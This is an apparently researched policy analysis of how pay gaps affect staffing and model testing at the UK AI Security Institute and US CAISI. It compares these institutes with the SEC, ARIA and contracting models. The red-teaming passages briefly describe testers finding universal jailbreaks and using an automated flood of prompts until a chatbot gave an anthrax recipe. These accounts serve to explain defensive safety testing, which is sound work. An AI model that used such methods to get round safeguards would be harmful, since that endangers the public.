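Some people worry that higher pay would attract applicants who care about money and not public service. Economists have tested this by randomly varying how the same public or charitable job is advertised across different places.

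| Country | Job | What differed between adverts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Government community development agent | 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month | Abler applicants with no loss of motivation |
| Uganda | Village health promoter for a nonprofit | Low, middle or high expected earnings | More applicants, but fewer with strong social motives |
| Zambia | Government community health worker | Emphasis on career or on community | More talented recruits who did better work |

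In the Mexican experiment, reported in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) advertised jobs at 106 recruitment sites and tested more than 2,000 applicants on intelligence, personality and attitudes to public service. The higher salary attracted people who scored better on the intelligence test and had earned more in their previous jobs. These applicants were at least as interested in public service as the others. Raising the salary by a third also made people about 35% more likely to accept an offer. The researchers did not measure how well the recruits did the job.

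In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) studied recruitment for a new job with the nonprofit BRAC in Uganda. Because the job was new, nobody knew what it would pay, and the adverts gave different but truthful figures from the range of likely earnings. More villagers applied where the advertised figure was higher, but they also thought the job was less useful to the community, which put off the most socially motivated people. The most socially motivated recruits stayed longest and performed best.

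In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera, Davenport and Lee (2020) studied the effect of advertising a career when the salary stayed the same. Some recruitment posters in Zambia promised a career in the health service, while others emphasized helping the community. The career posters attracted some people with less interest in helping others, but selection panels mostly rejected them because they also tended to be less talented. The people hired through the career posters were as socially motivated as those hired through the community posters, and made 29% more household visits. The share of malnourished children in their areas fell by about a quarter.

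None of these experiments involved people with a competing offer of $300,000. In Mexico, the lower salary was higher than what about two-thirds of local workers earned, and the higher one exceeded what about four-fifths earned. AISI is in a similar position to the Mexican employer when it recruits a virologist from a university post that pays £45,000. The Mexican result suggests that better pay would attract stronger virologists without driving away the committed ones.

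The result from Mexico carries over less well to engineers. If AISI raised its top technical salary by 10%, it would pay £159,500, which is £90,500 below the bottom of Anthropic's London range before counting shares. The increase would only change the minds of people who were already close to accepting. Some of them may be the people AISI wants, but there is no reason to expect the same response as in Mexico.

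The Ugandan result is a weaker argument against paying AI experts more. Villagers used the pay to guess what an unfamiliar job was for. A researcher who applies to AISI probably knows what it does and that a developer would pay more, so few would take a £160,000 salary as a sign that AISI no longer prioritised safety. The experiment is more relevant to a new biosecurity nonprofit, whose applicants may know little about it beyond the advert.

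The Zambian experiment suggests that AISI could attract ambitious people more cheaply by offering a visible route to more senior work, provided that its interviews still screened for motivation. Fixed two-year appointments make such a route hard to provide.

### Mission, access and workload

In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving argued that people should compare jobs by how much one more person would add. Every area of AI safety is short of staff, but the shortage is worse in technical work close to policy, especially of senior researchers. A senior researcher who joins an AI developer joins a team that already has several, while at AISI the same person might do work that nobody else in government can do. Irving asked many people for advice before moving, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice.

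Irving also had doubts about working for a developer, because safety research there makes models safer but also speeds up AI development in general. That trade-off made Irving uneasy day to day. The mission can therefore offset a large pay cut for some people, but it gives candidates no reason to accept lower pay if they think AI developers are the best place to reduce the risks.

Even for people who share Irving's aims, the argument becomes weaker with each senior researcher who accepts it. Irving acknowledged this, saying that it would be bad if everyone in technical safety worked close to policy. The argument also applies less to a junior engineer who maintains test software. Irving wrote the essay to encourage applications, so it emphasizes AISI's advantages. Still, the argument explains why a public employer might fill a few exceptional posts despite the pay but struggle to fill ordinary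 ones.

Access to models can draw researchers to either AISI or a developer. AISI lets researchers compare unreleased models from competing companies, which no developer can do, so someone who wants to understand the whole industry has a reason to work there. Someone who wants to fix a particular model should probably join the company that makes it, because staff there can follow the model through training and change how the company builds it.

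Wallich described other obstacles at AISI in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Rigid promotion rules frustrate staff. Experts who have not lived in Britain long enough for clearance cannot share what they know in classified meetings. Civil service hiring methods adopted for fairness, such as hiding applicants' names, can make it harder to recognize a specialist who is well regarded in a small field. Higher salaries would not remove these obstacles, though Wallich thought AISI had shown that its mission could still attract strong technical people.

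Workload may be the most urgent of these problems. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that AISI staff were suffering from burnout. In a survey of people working in AI safety, discussed in *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, 68% had difficulty switching off from work and 60% reported imposter syndrome. The post compares these figures with ones a chatbot found for young academics, but the surveys asked different questions, so it is hard to say whether these problems are more common in AI safety than in other demanding fields.

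If exhaustion is driving people out, hiring more staff may be a better use of money than raising pay. Suppose AISI has 100 technical staff who earn £120,000 on average. A 10% raise would cost £1.2 million a year before pensions. The same amount would pay for about eight more people, including their pensions, and slightly reduce everyone's workload. That would help only if AISI could find eight people with the right skills at its current pay, which is easier for some jobs than for others.

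## What the pay gap does to public testing of AI models

If a safety institute pays too little, more candidates refuse its offers and more staff leave, leaving fewer experienced people to test the models that developers offer it before release. Nobody has measured how large this effect is at AISI or CAISI. AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models while paying far less than the developers do. One of its most serious setbacks in 2026 came when the White House asked American companies to withhold their new models.

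### A simple staffing calculation

If an organization hires the same number of people and loses the same share of its staff every year, its headcount eventually settles at yearly hires divided by the exit rate. Thirty hires a year sustain 150 people at an exit rate of 20%, because 20% of 150 is 30, but only 100 people at an exit rate of 30%.

New recruits also need time to learn the job. If that takes six months, an average of 15 are still learning at any time, and the number of fully productive staff falls from 135 to 85 when the exit rate rises from 20% to 30%.

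The figures in the table are illustrative, since neither AISI nor CAISI publishes its exit rate. In the rows with 24 hires, the institute makes 40 offers a year and the acceptance rate falls from 75% to 60%.

| Illustration | Hires a year | Exit rate | Headcount | Fully productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 20% | 150 | 135 |
| More staff leave | 30 | 30% | 100 | 85 |
| More candidates refuse | 24 | 20% | 120 | 108 |
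| Both | 24 | 30% | 80 | 68 |
| Everyone leaves after two years | 30 | 50% | 60 | 45 |

Refusals and departures together halve the productive staff. The last row is an extreme version of AISI's 24-month appointments. AISI's actual exit rate should be lower because some people can stay longer, but an institute that used only such appointments would lose a quarter of each person's stay to training.

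The decline would be slow. If the exit rate rose from 20% to 30% today, headcount would fall from 150 to 135 in the first year and to about 125 after two years, halfway to 100. AISI is only three years old, so it could still report a healthy headcount while getting steadily worse at keeping staff.

Higher pay would reverse only part of such a loss. If half the additional departures were for money and the rest were because of exhaustion or politics, matching outside offers would lower the exit rate to 25% and raise headcount to 120, recovering 20 of the 50 lost posts.

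### From staff to tests

Developers decide when to release their models, so an institute cannot spread its work evenly over the year. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). An institute that wanted to test all three before release would have needed enough staff to run three tests at once.

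The pay gap makes small specialist teams fragile. Suppose a thorough biology test takes four specialists three weeks. An institute with eight specialists can test two models at once. If one resigns, it can test only one model thoroughly in that time. The remaining seven could still split between two models, but they would have to skip some tests or finish after the release.

Tests also take longer as developers improve their safeguards. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reported that AISI's red teamers once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, but now need longer. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Six hours is still manageable, but if each model took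 six weeks, a team that tested one at a time could finish only eight or nine a year.

Software can do some of the testing. The Star described four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe. With better tools and more computing power, the same four people could test more models. But an institute would still need a qualified biologist to judge whether a recipe would work.

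A shortage of experience is harder to notice than a vacancy. An institute might fill every post with bright recent graduates and test every model on time, but miss an attack that a veteran would have tried. Breaking a model's safeguards is a useful result whoever does it, but a failed attempt is reassuring only if the testers are good enough that a real attacker would probably have failed too. Experienced staff will therefore matter more as safeguards improve and more attempts fail. These are also the staff for whom developers can most easily outbid AISI.

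### What AISI has achieved at its pay

In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) credited AISI with testing more than 30 of the most advanced models, securing access agreements with the major developers and growing to more than 100 technical staff. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) had already reported more than 30 models in December 2025. That total covers about two years of testing, an average of one model every three or four weeks. AISI has not published a newer count, so readers cannot tell whether it tested more or fewer models in 2026.

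AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, according to Beaumont. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told The Star that developers try to fix what the team finds and then report back. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the purpose of the testing was to find vulnerabilities and fix them "before they are widely used," Computer Weekly reported.

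AISI can also work quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the US with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. The testing may have taken longer than that, since Anthropic may have given AISI the model earlier. Even so, AISI had enough skilled people to assess one of the year's most closely watched models while the findings were still useful.

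According to The Star, many AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies, and some call their time at AISI a "tour of duty." Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, also conclude that AISI has brought top technical talent into government despite its lower salaries. They cite the Civil Service Commission's account of AISI's recruitment, which is mainly about hiring faster, so speed may be part of the reason.

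Pay may still matter. Journalists who visit AISI meet the people who accepted its offers, and nobody interviews the engineers who refused. With the staff it failed to hire, AISI might have tested 45 models instead of 30, or tested the same 30 more thoroughly.

### Signs that hiring limits AISI

Someone at AISI said in September 2026 that hiring was its bottleneck, and The Star had called recruiting a challenge in May. Low pay is only one possible cause. A raise would help AISI hire engineers who have the right clearance and a better offer elsewhere, but not a virologist who cannot get clearance.

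Members of Parliament are worried too. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, attributes AISI's success to voluntary cooperation from developers and access to talent, and concludes that the UK must protect and strengthen both. But most of the ten gaps it lists in Britain's AI safety framework are missing rules and legal powers, such as a power to obtain models or stop a dangerous release, and none is a shortage of testers.

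Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff, whom they consider its most critical asset. They advise it not to fund research or lead the use of AI in public services. They do not claim that AISI has already had to cut back its testing, and there is no public example of it canceling, narrowing or delaying a test because it lacked staff.

AISI uses outsiders for some tests. It worked with the security company Gray Swan on an exercise that found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. This is weak evidence of a staff shortage. AISI might have chosen the same approach even with twice as many staff, because a large number of outside attackers will try things that a small team would never think of.

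### CAISI's record

CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments, so its testing in 2026 is much harder to judge. Its summer assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is publicly known, but there is no published total for the year. CAISI may have tested very few unreleased American models, or it may have tested many without telling anyone outside government.

CAISI's potential workload is large. A senior official told Politico in September that US policy was to review "every new frontier model" before companies shared it with foreign partners. The official did not say which agency would do each review, but CAISI is an obvious candidate. Its budget can pay for about 28 people. If CAISI split them evenly among its six teams, fewer than five would work on chemistry and biology. If three new models arrived on the same day, those specialists would have to assess all three on top of any work they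 already had.

CAISI has some outside help. In October, the data company Scale published DualChem, a test of whether models pose a risk in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Government agencies can use a test like this without writing it themselves. They still need chemists to interpret the results, and a published test becomes less reliable if developers train their models on the questions.

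Pay does not seem to explain most of CAISI's difficulties. AISI's top technical salary is almost identical to CAISI's, yet AISI has more than 100 technical staff, while CAISI probably has a few dozen people in total. AISI's annual budget is also eight or nine times as large. The Star's figures of £360 million for AISI and $10 million for CAISI exaggerate the difference, because the AISI figure must cover several years.

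CAISI hires in a more expensive market than AISI, so at its current salaries it might struggle to grow to AISI's size even with AISI's budget. But its smaller budget already limits how many people it can hire.

Political decisions have also affected the expertise available to the US government. Federal News Network's October 2026 commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* called for the government to start rebuilding its expertise immediately. If CAISI's testing gets worse after the changes of director and the confusion over whom its staff work for, the decline would be hard to attribute to salaries, which barely changed.

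### The 2026 interruption of AISI's access

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners.

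Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, saying that only certain American organizations could use it. The company said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible. The request also fitted a wider pattern, since by July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

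The administration then changed its mind. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with AISI before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI probably went without Mythos 5.1 for longer, because Anthropic was already withholding it when Politico published its story.

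At its average pace, AISI would normally miss less than one test during a 17-day interruption. This one was more serious because the two developers had just launched three models. AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 at all. It could still test models on public sale, but by then any attacker could use them too.

Even if AISI had raised pay over the previous year and increased its productive staff from 85 to 135, as in the staffing example, it would still have been unable to test Mythos 5.1. AISI has no legal power to demand a model. The October reversal allows American companies to share their models again but does not require them to.

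The interruption could, however, make AISI's pay a bigger problem. Access to unreleased models is one of the main reasons to work at AISI. If the White House or a developer can withdraw that access at any time, some candidates will want higher pay to compensate, and others will join a developer instead.

AISI's researchers are not told how companies train their most advanced models, according to The Star. A tester who has been given a model but does not know what data the company trained it on may have to guess why it can provide dangerous information. A former employee of that company might guess better, but could not lawfully pass on its secrets.

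Computing power also limits testing, and it comes out of the same budget as salaries. If CAISI spent $3 million of its $10 million on computing, the remaining $7 million would pay for about 20 people instead of 28. If it spent nothing on computing, it could employ all 28, but they could not run large automated tests.

### How much governments and developers rely on the results

British ministers now rely on AISI for more than reports on individual models. On November 30, 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and quoted a letter from AISI to explain the risk. AISI's directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they said they were highly uncertain.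 Burnham called AISI a "global asset," according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

If AISI lost its most experienced researchers, it could still write a confident letter to a prime minister who uses its advice to set policy, and few people in Downing Street would be able to tell that the analysis had become weaker. Losing staff could therefore lead to worse decisions about AI in general, even if AISI kept its tests on schedule.

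Burnham's plans would also require more experts. One of Burnham's four proposed principles was that independent specialists should check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. If AISI placed three people at each of five developers, it would need 15, or about 15% of its present technical staff. AISI might struggle to keep these specialists, because they would work every day beside company employees who earned several times as much.

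Demand for security researchers is also growing. Burnham said that organizations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. AISI and the centre recruit from the same small group of people, so rapid hiring at one could leave the other short of staff.

Ministers do not treat AISI's tests as enough protection on their own. *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI minister thought countries also had to build up their own defenses. A hospital that fixes its software quickly is safer even if AISI misses a dangerous ability in a new model.

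Developers use AISI's findings to repair their safeguards, but they rely on the institute less than ministers do. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos 5.1 to American organizations without waiting for a British test. The parliamentary committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act if it disagrees with the government's assessment of a model. Higher pay might help AISI find more flaws, but a developer could still release the model.

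### Evidence that would isolate the effect of pay

To show that low pay had reduced testing, someone would have to connect a refused offer or a resignation to a test that an institute then did badly, late or not at all. The public evidence is missing at most points:

| Step | What would show an effect of pay | What is public for AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Share of offers refused, with reasons, for each type of job | General statements that hiring is hard |
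| Departures | Exit rate for each team, with reasons and next employers | Individual cases |
| Testing | Models that staff had access to but could not test properly because a post was empty | No known case |
| Decisions | A release or policy that went ahead on a late or incomplete test for that reason | No known case |

The institutes may well have some of this information. AISI could publish anonymous figures on how many offers each team made in a year, how many candidates declined because of pay, and how long the resulting vacancies lasted. It could also report how long it had access to each model before release and which planned tests it did not finish. Security concerns might justify leaving out the models' names.

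Figures on how many people refuse or leave public jobs over pay could overstate its effect. Candidates may cite pay because it is a polite reason to refuse, and people who leave because they are exhausted may also move to a higher salary. A company may also offer work that the person would have preferred even without the extra money.

A change in pay for only one group would be more convincing evidence. Suppose AISI added £20,000 to the allowance for security researchers and left biologists' pay alone. If over the next year it filled security vacancies sooner and finished more cyber tests before release, while hiring and testing in biology stayed the same, higher pay would be the likely cause. AISI would still have to check that developers had not cut their hiring of security researchers that year.

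## Other ways to staff public testing

AISI and CAISI have options beyond allowances and faster hiring. A government can let an agency set its own pay, as Congress did for US bank regulators in 1989 and for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, in 2002. It can also move its testers to a body outside the civil service, borrow them from other employers, or pay an outside organization to run the tests. These options could provide more people to test the models AISI receives, but none would give AISI a legal right to test a model.

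### Pay parity at the financial regulators

Congress freed the bank regulators from the federal pay scale during the savings and loan crisis, when many American lenders failed. The law, as reproduced on OpenJurist, requires the regulators to tell each other and Congress what they pay and to "seek to maintain comparability." GAO's *Financial Regulators* (2007) explains that Congress did not want them competing with each other for the same employees.

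The SEC still had to pay ordinary federal salaries. By 2002, other financial regulators paid up to 40% more for similar work, according to the SEC's *Pay Parity Implementation*. A second-year lawyer could earn at most $72,000 at the SEC but $97,800 at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. In fiscal 2000, the SEC lost staff at about twice the government-wide rate, including more than 17% of its lawyers.

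| Fiscal year | SEC exit rate | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 13.8% | Ordinary federal pay for most staff |
| 2001 | 8.5% | Pay supplement for lawyers, accountants and examiners |
| 2003 | 1.5% | Pay parity |
| 2013–2021 | 2.9%–5.3% | Pay parity |
| 2025 | 18% | Pay parity, but government incentives to leave |

The 2003 figure comes from William Donaldson, then the SEC's chairman, in Government Executive's *Chairman says filling vacant SEC jobs has been difficult* (2004). The later figures come from GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), and those for 2013 to 2021 cover only the SEC's main professions.

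Parity probably contributed to the decline but did not cause all of it. The exit rate had already fallen by more than a third in 2001, when the SEC was paying only a supplement and the technology boom had ended. Good pay also does not protect an agency from losing staff because of political decisions. In 2025, 599 of the 871 people who left took a government offer to retire early, resign or accept a payment for leaving.

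The SEC also found it easier to keep people than to hire them. It had 525 vacancies in April 2004, partly because Congress had funded more than 800 new posts. Officials said pay parity had helped them recruit, but accountants remained scarce because private employers paid more, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2004). In 2003 Congress had to relax the hiring rules for accountants, economists and examiners.

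Higher pay did not make the SEC better managed either. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission Human Capital Survey* (2004) found that its lawyers, accountants and examiners were much happier with their pay than in 2001, but less satisfied with their supervisors and with how managers communicated. A raise might likewise leave an AISI researcher happier with their pay but still exhausted or frustrated by promotion rules.

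The evidence that staff shortages hurt an agency's work is better for the SEC than for AISI. GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002) found that shortages had delayed critical tasks, including issuing guidance, and left the SEC reacting to problems instead of anticipating them.

The SEC argued that its staff should not earn far less than other public employees doing almost the same job. It accepted that public service always involves some sacrifice, and never tried to match law firms, which were offering its departing senior lawyers $185,000 to $250,000. The same argument for parity would help CAISI, because Homeland Security can normally pay a cyber specialist up to $292,300, about $95,000 more than CAISI's cap. AISI would gain less, because few British public employers pay technical staff more than it does.

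Pay parity could also reduce competition between public employers. In each year from 1990 to 2006, only 1% to 8% of the people who moved or resigned from the financial regulators went to another one. The figures begin after the 1989 law, so they cannot prove that the law kept the share low. A similar rule in Britain would give Porton Down's biologists less reason to move to AISI, but the government would have to raise pay at Porton Down.

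### Charging the industry

The SEC put the cost of pay parity at $76 million for fiscal 2003, about $25,000 for each of its roughly 3,000 employees. It expected to collect $1.33 billion in fees that year from stock exchanges, companies that register securities, and companies involved in mergers.

Even so, the White House left parity out of its budget request. Congress provided full funding after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, as part of a 45% increase in the SEC's budget. The SEC can spend its fees only when Congress lets it, while the bank regulators have more control over their income because they do not go through the regular appropriations process. A fee on AI developers would help CAISI pay higher salaries only if Congress let it spend the money.

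The fee would be small for these companies. If six of them split the $84 million a year that CAISI would need for all its tasks, each would pay $14 million a year, about 0.01% of the $131 billion in cash that Anthropic held before its listing.

Developers could reasonably object to paying more than the testing costs. SEC fees once raised far more than the agency's budget, and critics called the surplus an unwarranted tax on capital, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Securities Fees and SEC Pay Parity*. A law could cap the total fees collected from AI developers at the cost of the tests.

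The bigger worry is that a tester would go easy on the companies that pay its staff. Banking offers some indirect evidence. State and federal supervisors take turns examining certain American banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how they treat the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* found that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did. A related study, *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation*, attributed the difference to state regulators' concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. It found no evidence that state regulators were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks.

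If that explanation is right, a tester with too little money may be more lenient than one with a secure income from fees. Ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain also have a reason to avoid offending them, whoever funds AISI. The form of the fee matters more than who pays it. If every large developer has to pay a fixed amount whatever the test results, none of them can punish AISI by withholding money, but if developers can choose their tester and negotiate the price, they can take their business to the most lenient tester.

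### The cost of £100,000 raises at AISI

Suppose AISI gave each of 100 technical staff another £100,000 a year. It has about £66 million a year to spend.

| What the cost includes | Cost per year | Share of AISI's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pay only | £10.0 million | 15% |
| Plus employer's national insurance at 15% | £11.5 million | 17% |
| Plus pension contributions at 28.97% | £14.4 million | 22% |

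AISI could avoid the pension cost by adding the money to the non-pensionable technical allowance. A Level 7 researcher would then earn £245,000, which is £5,000 below the bottom of Anthropic's range for London research engineers, and would receive no shares. AISI could instead use the £11.5 million to hire more than 70 people at £120,000 each, after allowing for employer costs, if it could find them.

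The raises would also seem unfair to other civil servants. A Level 7 researcher would earn £82,500 more than the maximum AISI advertised for its director. A team leader at the UK Health Security Agency, on £56,185, might reasonably ask why running a virology team pays less than a quarter as much as testing AI models. American politicians had a similar argument about the SEC. Dan Burton, who chaired the House Government Reform Committee, objected to exempting the agency from civil service pay rules, according to PLANSPONSOR.

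The SEC dealt with some of this through its pay scale. It planned raises of at least 8% for staff in Washington and larger ones for experienced lawyers, accountants and examiners, who had been the hardest to keep. It also set supervisors' pay about 6% above that of the people they managed. AISI could likewise reserve the £100,000 raises for its 20 hardest-to-replace specialists. That would cost £2.3 million including national insurance, or 3.5% of its budget. The other 80 specialists might be annoyed, but AISI could defend the raises by showing which tests would stop if those 20 left.

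AISI cannot outbid AI developers, however. OpenAI expected its share-based pay to grow by about $3 billion a year, more than 200 times the £10 million in this example. If developers noticed that AISI's offers were attracting people they wanted, they could raise their own at little cost.

AISI does not have to outbid developers for everyone. Some of its staff have already turned down much higher offers, and a raise would matter most to those who want to stay but cannot afford to, perhaps because they have children or want to buy a home in London. The SEC reduced its exit rate without matching law firm pay, though this is only a rough guide for AISI because the private offers to SEC lawyers did not include AI company shares.

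### ARIA's pay freedom

Britain has already created one public research body with more freedom over pay. Parliament set up ARIA, the research funder that Matt Clifford used to chair, under its own law in 2022. The science secretary sets the chief executive's pay and must approve that of other executive directors, but ARIA does not use the standard civil service pay scale. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025—26* (2026) reveals how it has used this freedom:

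| ARIA employee | Pay, 2025–26 | Nearest AISI comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | £72,313 | Level 3, £65,000–£75,000 |
| Median | £92,925 | Level 4, £85,000–£95,000 |
| 75th percentile | £140,000 | Level 7, £145,000 |
| Chief AI scientist | £255,000–£260,000 | None |
| Chief executive | £380,000–£385,000 | Director, £100,000–£162,500 |

The first three ARIA figures cover its whole workforce, including administrators, while AISI's levels are for technical staff. The two executives' figures are yearly salaries and exclude performance pay. Most of ARIA's employees earn salaries that AISI could also offer, so ARIA has used its freedom to set pay mainly for its highest-paid staff. The salary of its chief AI scientist, Ant Rowstron, is slightly above the bottom of Anthropic's London range. AISI cannot offer its chief scientist a similar salary on its published scale.

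High executive pay may have helped ARIA recruit. Its chair said that hundreds of qualified people from around the world applied to be chief executive. ARIA hired Kathleen Fisher from DARPA, the US defense research agency. But AISI, which did not have ARIA's freedom to set pay, attracted Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind.

ARIA's exit rate rose from 7.5% to 17.3% in 2025–26. This includes people whose fixed-term contracts or secondments ended, so it does not mean that ARIA's pay is too low. ARIA is free to pay more, but over a third of its staff were on fixed terms rather than in permanent jobs.

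Moving AISI to a body like ARIA would also mean replacing its pension, one of the best parts of its package. ARIA's basic pension contribution is 5% of salary, so a Level 7 researcher would need a salary of about £158,700 to match the combined value of AISI's cash pay and pension. That is a raise of £13,700 just to make up for the smaller pension contribution.

A separate body might also find it harder to use government secrets, because ministers and the security agencies might trust it less than AISI. This would depend more on how the body was set up than on what it paid. Contractors' staff at American nuclear laboratories hold high-level clearances, so people do not have to be civil servants to do classified work. Ministers could also let a board set AISI's salaries while keeping control of its priorities.

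### A National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a similar change for the US. The Commerce Department would choose a university or nonprofit to run a federally funded research and development center, a laboratory that does long-term work for the government. The university or nonprofit would employ the scientists, so the federal pay cap would not apply to them, as is the case at Los Alamos. They would study AI models, test them for security risks and help write international standards.

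The Federation suggests that a prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the size of the full laboratory, it points to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million.

That comparison probably understates the cost of the larger laboratory. A budget of $130 million for 700 people is about $186,000 each, including computing, buildings and administration. An employee on CAISI's 2025 pay cap costs $350,000 a year in total, so $130 million would pay for about 370 such employees, with nothing left for computing. The laboratory could legally pay more than CAISI, but not to 700 people on that budget.

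Recent centers of this type have taken about 18 months to set up. The Commerce Department already sponsors one for cybersecurity. It announced its plans in April 2013 and took 17 months to choose MITRE, a nonprofit, to run the center. A laboratory announced in January 2027 might therefore open in mid-2028, after developers had released several more generations of models. It would be faster for Congress to let each agency hire up to 20 "Highly Qualified AI Experts" outside the usual pay range, as Mahmood proposes.

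The main risk is that a laboratory with higher salaries would hire away CAISI's best people and leave nobody in government able to judge the laboratory's work. Federal rules address this risk by requiring an agency to show, before it creates a center, that it has enough expertise of its own to evaluate the center's work. The Federation would have CAISI do that evaluation, so Commerce would have to pay for the laboratory and still keep good scientists at CAISI on capped salaries. The proposal recommends regular staff exchanges, which could make CAISI's jobs more attractive by giving its scientists time to do research at the laboratory.

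Other centers have had problems with government micromanagement, and some have drifted beyond their original purpose. The Federation counts freedom to publish among the laboratory's main attractions, because company researchers often cannot publish their best work. If the laboratory had to keep its results secret, as CAISI now does, it would have to rely more on salaries to attract staff.

### Borrowed staff

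Borrowing people can avoid the pay cap without creating a new institution. The arrangements differ in who pays and where the person works afterward:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Where the person goes afterward |
|---|---|---|
| US Tech Force fellowship | The agency | Any employer |
| Part-time reserve | The agency, for days worked | Back to their regular job |
| Loan from a university or nonprofit | The agency and home employer can share the cost | Back to the home employer |
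| Pentagon exchange with a company | The company | Back to the company |

Agencies pay for the Tech Force fellows they use. Mahmood suggests that Congress spend $50 million to cover a third of each fellow's salary. For 1,000 fellows, that is $50,000 each, which implies an average salary of about $150,000. The subsidy would let CAISI employ more people on the same budget but would not help it compete with developers on pay. Mahmood also proposes $100 million for a part-time reserve at the Pentagon, including the cost of security clearances.

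Short stays also waste a lot of time on training. The SEC estimated that its recruits were at most 50% productive by the end of their first year and 80% by the end of their second. If their productivity rose steadily from zero, a recruit would do the equivalent of about three months of full work over one year and 11 months over two years. An experienced AI researcher should learn faster than a young securities lawyer, but a one-year fellow may still leave soon after becoming useful.

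A part-time reserve would avoid much of this loss, because members who came back every year would not have to relearn the job and could keep their clearances between tests.

AI companies are the most obvious source of borrowed engineers, but borrowing from them also raises the most problems. An OpenAI engineer who spent six months at CAISI would return knowing how the government tests OpenAI's models. If they had also tested a Google model, they would know about a competitor's weaknesses. The Pentagon's program bars borrowed employees from seeing nonpublic information that would be commercially valuable to their own company, a rule that would probably exclude them from most tests of a rival's unreleased model. Conflict-of-interest rules would also prevent many of them from testing their own employer's models.

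CAISI could still use company engineers if it kept them away from the models. They could build test software, improve its security or train permanent staff. CAISI could borrow testers from universities, nonprofits and government laboratories. Those employers would need money to replace the testers, or borrowing them would leave places such as biodefense laboratories short of staff.

### Bought testing

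Governments can also buy a finished test and let the contractor set its staff's pay. Possible suppliers include Gray Swan, RAND and SecureBio, which already have ties to AISI or CAISI. Buying tests makes the most sense when the government needs a rare skill for only a few weeks, or when several developers release models at once.

There is no standard public price for a contracted test, so this estimate is rough. Suppose, as before, that a thorough biology test takes four specialists three weeks, or 12 weeks of work, which is a quarter of one person's working year. If a contractor paid each specialist $310,000 a year and had overheads in the same proportion as CAISI's, the test would cost about $139,000 before any profit. Four CAISI specialists at the pay cap would cost about $1.4 million a year however many tests they did. On these assumptions, buying tests is cheaper for up to about ten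 a year. Above that, CAISI would save money by employing its own team, provided it could hire one.

Contractors that also work for developers, as SecureBio has for OpenAI, may be reluctant to embarrass them. Governments could require contractors to disclose this income and have government experts repeat some tests without warning. This would take fewer government experts than running every test, but they would have to be skilled enough to recognize a badly run one. NIST says CAISI already checks whether benchmarks are statistically valid.

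AISI and CAISI may soon have more competition for these contractors. The White House said in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. If each company's auditor needed ten technical experts, that would be 60 people, about twice as many as CAISI's $10 million budget can pay for. Because the developers would be paying, the auditors could probably offer much higher salaries than CAISI.

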